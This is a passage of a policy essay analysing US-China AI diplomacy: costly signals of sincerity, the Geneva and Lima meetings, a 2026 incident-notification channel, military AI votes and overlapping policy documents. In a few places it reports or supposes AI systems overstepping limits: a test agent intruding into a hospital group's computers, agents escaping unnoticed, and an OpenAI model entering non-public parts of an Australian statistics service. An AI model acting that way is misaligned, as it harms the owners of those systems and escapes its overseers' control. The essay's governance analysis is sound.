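| The rival's act | Sincere rivals who would do it | Insincere rivals who would do it | Belief in sincerity if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
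|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of concern | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Costly act | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |
| The same costly act, judged by a more suspicious official | 50% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Extremely costly act | 5% | 0.5% | 81% | 29% |

With these numbers, about twenty independent statements would raise belief as much as one costly act. Twenty speeches by the same ministry would do much less, because diplomats who repeat an agreed line are not making independent statements. The last column may also partly explain why governments sign so many vague declarations. Signing one raises belief by only three points, but refusing lowers it by twelve.

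Recent restraint, such as Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing a model's weights and Washington's request for testing before release, falls somewhere between a statement and an act that requires real sacrifice. Both steps involve some sacrifice in a fast-moving market. But a company that cares only about its reputation might also accept a short delay, and Washington has its own security reasons for wanting early access to models.

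The calculation also assumes that the official judges the rival's act fairly, which experiments give reason to doubt. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment with a representative American sample, participants saw another state's mobilization of even a small part of its army as real hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of a large part as conciliatory. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun 2019) reports two experiments on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Americans most likely to change their minds were those who least needed reassurance, so costly signals drove opinion further apart. This matches the suspicious official in the table, who thinks a clever opponent would send a costly signal too.

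The reputation of the leader making a proposal also matters. In 2021 political scientists asked 4,575 American adults to imagine a Russian president closing either one or most of Russia's military bases in the Arctic. Half were told that he favoured military solutions (a hawk) and half that he favoured diplomacy (a dove). Participants generally thought the hawk less sincere than the dove when both made the same gesture, and a larger gesture did not reduce the difference. If the closures would still have left Russia the stronger power in the Arctic, participants strongly opposed reducing American forces, whichever leader made the offer.

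Leaders who want to reassure a rival about AI therefore face two problems. A reputation for competing hard makes their gestures less believable, and the people who most need convincing respond least. But these experiments were about troops and nuclear fuel, which people recognize as threats. Few voters could say whether delaying a model's release is a large or small concession. Officials with technical advisers could judge this better, although studies comparing leaders with the public mostly find that the two groups respond alike.

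### Suspicion without refusal

Governments often accept proposals that they regard as self-interested, so the pessimist's argument is weakest in assuming that suspicion leads to refusal. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, defended new AI talks with China in July 2026 as "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she said that talking would show Washington where China was heading with AI and where it was vulnerable, which Washington would need to know to exploit it. Chu assumed that both sides were competing and concluded that the United States should attend. However, her remarks would give a Chinese official who read them another reason to suspect the talks.

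In *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, Cameron (2025) finds that both superpowers used the idea of "strategic stability" to justify their own aims and disagreed about what it should mean in a treaty. They signed START I in 1991 without reconciling the two views. In Cameron's account, Washington's conception of stability triumphed over Moscow's and prepared the way for arms control under American military primacy. The case shows that rivals sometimes accept what they recognize as positioning, but it also suggests that the stronger party may decide what the shared norm means.

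A government that adopts a norm for advantage may have to honour it later because others can use its own words against it. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical entrapment, and used it to explain why the European Union admitted the countries of Central and Eastern Europe even though several members expected to lose money or influence. Those members had long described the Community as open to all European democracies. When the applicants and their supporters quoted these promises, the reluctant governments could not refuse without losing credibility, so they gave way.

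China's principle of human control over AI partly fits this pattern. Beijing gave up little by announcing it in 2023, and doing so helped China look responsible beside Washington. The principle has since entered the national safety framework, and Xi has repeated it in Washington. Chinese diplomats can therefore hardly dismiss loss of control as a Western obsession, and a foreign negotiator who wants to know how China checks its models can start by quoting Xi. But there is no clear evidence that foreign pressure brought this about. Concern about loss of control existed in China before the 2023 initiative, and the leadership may have meant what it said.

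The United States accepted wording on access and non-discrimination in both 2024 UN resolutions on AI, and China's ambassador promptly cited that wording against American investment rules. The United States still extended its chip controls in November 2026.

The difference is probably the audience. The members of the European Union valued their standing with one another and expected to work together for decades. An American president loses little by disappointing Beijing, and the current one does not consider himself bound by promises that Biden's diplomats made. Holding a rival to its stated commitments therefore depends more on domestic audiences or on other countries whose opinion both rivals care about. When the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, largely to win recognition of Europe's post-war borders, its own dissidents used the human rights provisions against it. China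 gives its critics less room than the Soviet Union did, though its scientists can quote the Party's warnings about AI without much risk.

### When leadership is at stake

A realist can accept all of this and still doubt that it helps. Words can entrap a government only when breaking them would hurt it more than keeping them, and a government can prove its sincerity through sacrifice only if it is willing to make one. If officials believe that leadership in AI will decide their country's military and economic position, they may fear that slowing down first, the most convincing act, would lose them that leadership. Even a sincere government would then rarely do it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* quotes the opening of Trump's AI Action Plan, which says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. On this view, START I was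 possible because the Soviet Union was losing ground, and neither Washington nor Beijing thinks it is losing ground now.

The last row of the table represents this reply. An act that required an extreme sacrifice would still raise belief in a rival's sincerity to 81 per cent, but fewer than two in every hundred rivals would ever perform it. Its absence would prove little, because nearly all sincere rivals would also fail to act. Realists can reasonably say that convincing signals will be rare, but they sometimes overlook that the lack of such signals is then no proof of insincerity.

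Voters seem less committed to leadership than the realist assumes. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that they wanted American dominance in AI but preferred to have partnerships among several countries, or between government and business, oversee the most powerful systems. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, also found that people preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Survey respondents do not have to deal with the consequences of falling behind, so these results are better evidence that leaders have room to compromise than that they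 will.

Governments could also divide one large concession into several smaller ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of sincere rivals and 20 per cent of insincere ones would take a modest step, such as giving prompt notice of a dangerous accident. One step raises the belief that a rival is sincere from 30 to 56 per cent, and a second raises it to 79 per cent, almost as high as the single large concession would. This works only if the second step is independent of the first. An insincere government that has already made one small concession to look trustworthy would probably make another, so later steps would have to involve a greater sacrifice than earlier ones.

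## Narrow agreements between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for giving prompt notice of dangerous AI accidents, which is a small concession. They have not agreed on who should govern AI or on what makes it safe. Rival governments often leave such questions open and agree on one act that each will avoid or report. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of deal an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept the same outcome without sharing the same reasons. Chinese and American officials may want warning of an AI incident for different reasons, and neither side has to persuade the other. Stimmer would call this kind of agreement norm neglect and expect it to be fragile.

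### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, describes this as the first official bilateral dialogue on AI and calls its results modest. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Diplomats usually say "candid" when they have disagreed, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

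Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government put the sentence in its own summary of the meeting rather than in a joint document. The sentence covers only the decision itself, so AI could still sort satellite warnings or rank targets before a president decides. Neither country can inspect the other's command system. Both governments also gave up little by making the promise, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles.

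### In what sense the September talks were the first

Washington and Beijing did not hold another official dialogue on AI for more than two years after Geneva. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) describes this gap as remarkable given the pace of AI development. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

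The September talks in New York were the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had said in advance. Some reports left out that qualification and called them the first between the two countries. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described them as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, which were in their eighth round.

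The White House and the two foreign ministries had led the talks in Geneva, but in New York Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy. Economic officials can close deals, but they also negotiate over tariffs and chips, so either side could one day treat an AI safety promise as something to trade. They also do not test AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

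On 20 September Bessent said that Washington had proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

The leaders took up the proposal that week. On the afternoon of 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement. But that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and an incident channel, and China's State Council published its own version the next day.

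ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The texts are otherwise nearly identical. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text did not use it. Parallel texts let each leader announce the deal in his own vocabulary and name his own country first, as the separate summaries had done in Lima.

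### How an incident report would work

Suppose an AI agent under test at a Chinese laboratory gets into the computers of an American hospital group. The laboratory has to notice the intrusion and tell its government. Officials in Beijing then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report and, if it is, send a message to someone in Washington authorized to receive it. American officials then have to decide whether to believe the message.

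The governments have published little about any of these steps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as reportable or what should follow an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. A Tsinghua University expert quoted in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* has the same worry about malfunctioning systems.

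The best argument for the channel is that it could prevent that mistake. A government that finds a foreign agent in its networks will learn little from being told the agent is there, but it may learn from the message that nobody sent the agent on purpose. A government that did send it on purpose could send the same message, so an alert is believable only if it comes early and includes something an attacker would rather hide, such as the addresses the agent uses or a way to shut it down.

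Governments also have reason to keep quiet about an incident, because reporting it would show a rival that a laboratory has lost control of a model and roughly what the model can do. They are most tempted to keep quiet when an agent escapes and nobody outside notices, which is probably when an early warning would help most. The temptation is weakest when the victim will find out anyway, as Hugging Face did in July.

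In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. A nuclear explosion is easy to detect and define, so neither side had much room to dispute whether an event qualified. AI incidents happen far more often and range from trivial to grave.

Direct lines between Washington and Beijing also have a poor record. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The American ambassador had similar trouble after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. In 2023 the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call about the Chinese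 balloon that the United States had just shot down. Chinese officials may prefer silence until the leadership has agreed on a position, which could take too long if an AI agent is acting quickly.

Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures could help. He thinks the mechanism requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. An American participant in unofficial talks made a similar point in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), saying the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

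On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release and to discuss keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's published summary of the September agreement had not listed either subject.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi asked for closer coordination against AI risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xinhua's account does not mention the incident channel or say whether the November round of talks took place. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). At the start of December, the leaders had agreed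 to the channel, but it had no published procedure.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, repeating that a nuclear war must never be fought and promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) sums up its contents as nuclear war, UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts. The Lima sentence on human control would have fitted easily beside the pledge on nuclear war, so its absence from Croucher's summary suggests that nobody pressed hard for it.

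### Refusing in public

On 24 September, Trump named the Department of Justice as America's guardrail in a post. The same day, China's commerce ministry announced that the two governments had held their AI dialogue, and the White House announced the incident channel the next day. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

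Roytburg saw a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy. The gap is real but narrower than it looks. Trump objects to rules that would slow American companies, and the incident channel probably suited him because it does not limit what any company may train or sell. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that "little will change" in the competition itself, and pointed out that the plan has no role for the private companies that build the models.

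China, for its part, has to present a two-power dialogue as a supplement to the United Nations because it has complained about rule by a few countries. On 28 September a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was closer to the American model of governance and marked a shift in China's stance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

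China's position became awkward again in November, when the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI. Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry objected to closed "small circles" three days before Xi met Trump. A developing country could reply that a dialogue between China and the United States is even more exclusive. China's best defence is that the dialogue has so far made no rules for other countries.

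Both governments speak differently in public and in private, which lets them cooperate without giving up their positions on who should govern AI. This also weakens the agreement, because other countries can hold a government to what it says in public, and neither government has said much publicly about what it owes the other.

### Military AI

The UN's AI resolutions exclude military uses, so governments have discussed those in separate forums. In February 2023 the United States launched a non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It asks armed forces to follow international law, test their systems, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, including most EU members but not China.

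The declaration appeared at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organized in The Hague. Later summits took place in Seoul and A Coruña, Spain. The General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, voted on military AI in November 2025.

| Text | United States | China | EU members |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Most endorsed |
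| Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Most endorsed |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Most endorsed |
| First Committee, AI in nuclear command, November 2025 | Voted against | Did not vote in favour | Divided |
| First Committee, autonomous weapons, November 2025 | Voted against | Abstained | Nearly all in favour |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Several endorsed, including France and Germany |

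The Seoul Blueprint called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, but two months later in Lima Xi accepted human control over the decision to use them. Concern for status can explain the change, since the Blueprint came from a process that American allies had founded, while in Lima Xi spoke as Biden's equal. The difference in wording explains it at least as well. The Seoul phrase also covers early warning and intelligence, where armed forces have good reasons to use AI, so Xi may simply have accepted a narrower commitment in Lima.

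The 2025 votes also suggest that a text's scope affects who supports it. The resolution on nuclear command dealt with the risks of bringing AI into command, control and communications generally. It passed the committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Russia voted against it, and so did the United States, a year after an American president had affirmed the narrow sentence in Lima. Among EU members, Austria and Ireland voted in favour, and most of those in NATO did not.

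The American vote on autonomous weapons changed with the government. The United States supported resolutions on them in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it was one of five countries to vote against a similar one, which 156 countries supported. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them, and it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.

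### Sharing nuclear locks

American officials once helped the Soviet Union make its nuclear weapons safer. In the early 1960s the United States was fitting its own weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorization. Washington wanted Moscow to have such locks too, because a Soviet weapon fired by a rogue officer would still kill Americans. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks publicly at an academic conference, and Soviet engineers later built their own.

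China asked for help with nuclear warhead locks in the 1990s, and Washington did not provide it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares this case with American dealings with Russia and Pakistan in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that whether rivals can share a technology depends on the technology itself as well as on political will. The first locks were simple enough for an outsider to copy from a general description. Later ones were complex and sat deep inside the warhead, so explaining them required engineers to work together and risked revealing secrets about weapon design. Accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage in 1999 destroyed much of the trust between experts that this work required.

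The comparison is encouraging for incident alerts, which require little shared knowledge, but less so for Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods. General advice on how to test a model is easy to pass on, but a good test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen contains details about making pathogens, and a good hacking test contains working attacks. The nuclear case also differs from AI because the American government owned the locks and could decide alone to describe them, whereas private companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models.

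### Where the two countries' documents overlap

Ding also worked with Siddiqui and colleagues on their comparison of policy documents. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American texts in April 2024 and marked 430 relevant passages, using a classification of AI risks and policies adapted from Georgetown University's. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people. Two of them independently graded the overlap on each subject. "Strong" meant that nearly all the passages agreed, "moderate" that there were important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different concerns.

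| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Fragile systems; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; simulated attacks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

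Agreement is strongest on subjects where neither country has to give up much. It is among the weakest on disclosure of information, which is a bad sign for a channel for reporting incidents. A government can report an accident only if its companies report accidents to it, and the two countries' documents took different approaches to what companies must disclose.

A grade of "moderate" can hide a large practical difference. One Chinese state institute tested whether models discussed hazardous chemicals and classed the results as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much more a model helps someone build a weapon than the internet already does. A model that refuses to talk about nerve agents could pass the Chinese test while still having the knowledge that the American test is meant to detect. Officials exchanging "best practices" would need to recognize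 this difference before comparing scores.

The American evidence is now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, prominently including Biden's revoked order. The overlap on dangerous capabilities has probably grown since then, because China's 2026 framework covers models that deceive testers and Washington is again asking to test models before release.

### What makes a narrow deal hold

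Rivals have a reason to make a deal when they face the same harm, especially when that harm is clear. Moscow and Washington both understood that a stolen warhead endangered them both. The harm from AI accidents is less evenly shared, since an American model that breaks into an Australian database does not harm China.

Each side also needs a way to notice when the other breaks the deal, unless neither is tempted to break it. Nobody can verify compliance with the Lima statement, but it will probably hold because no leader wants to hand the launch decision to a machine. If a general became convinced that automatic retaliation was the only way to survive a surprise attack, the statement would do little to stop it. The incident channel needs checks more, because both sides will be tempted to stay silent from the first accident. Victims, security researchers and journalists will expose some failures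 to report. If both sides agreed on a list of reportable events, it would be easier to judge whether an exposed incident should have been reported.

A deal should also bring its proposer no special credit. Parallel announcements avoid this problem, but they produce two texts that may differ when it matters. The deal has also held despite other disputes. Washington accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale copying of American models two weeks before the September summit, and it extended its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi still asked for coordination on AI safety.

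The narrow agreements made so far have lasted largely because they require so little, and none of them limits how a company trains or releases a model. However, the same officials who handle a routine alert could later negotiate a more demanding agreement, and reporting an embarrassing accident would be a credible signal because it would hurt the government that reported it. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that both sides want to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

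Agreements between two governments also leave out everyone else who could be harmed. EconoTimes reports that during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The September agreement would not have required anyone to notify the Australian government of such an incident.

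Europe has no seat in the dialogue either, but it has its own reporting system. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers of the most capable models to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. These deadlines apply to companies, not governments, and they come with definitions, which the channel between Washington and Beijing still lacks. The Commission could therefore learn of an American accident before Beijing does. No public arrangement connects the two systems, and Washington would probably object if Brussels passed the news to Beijing.
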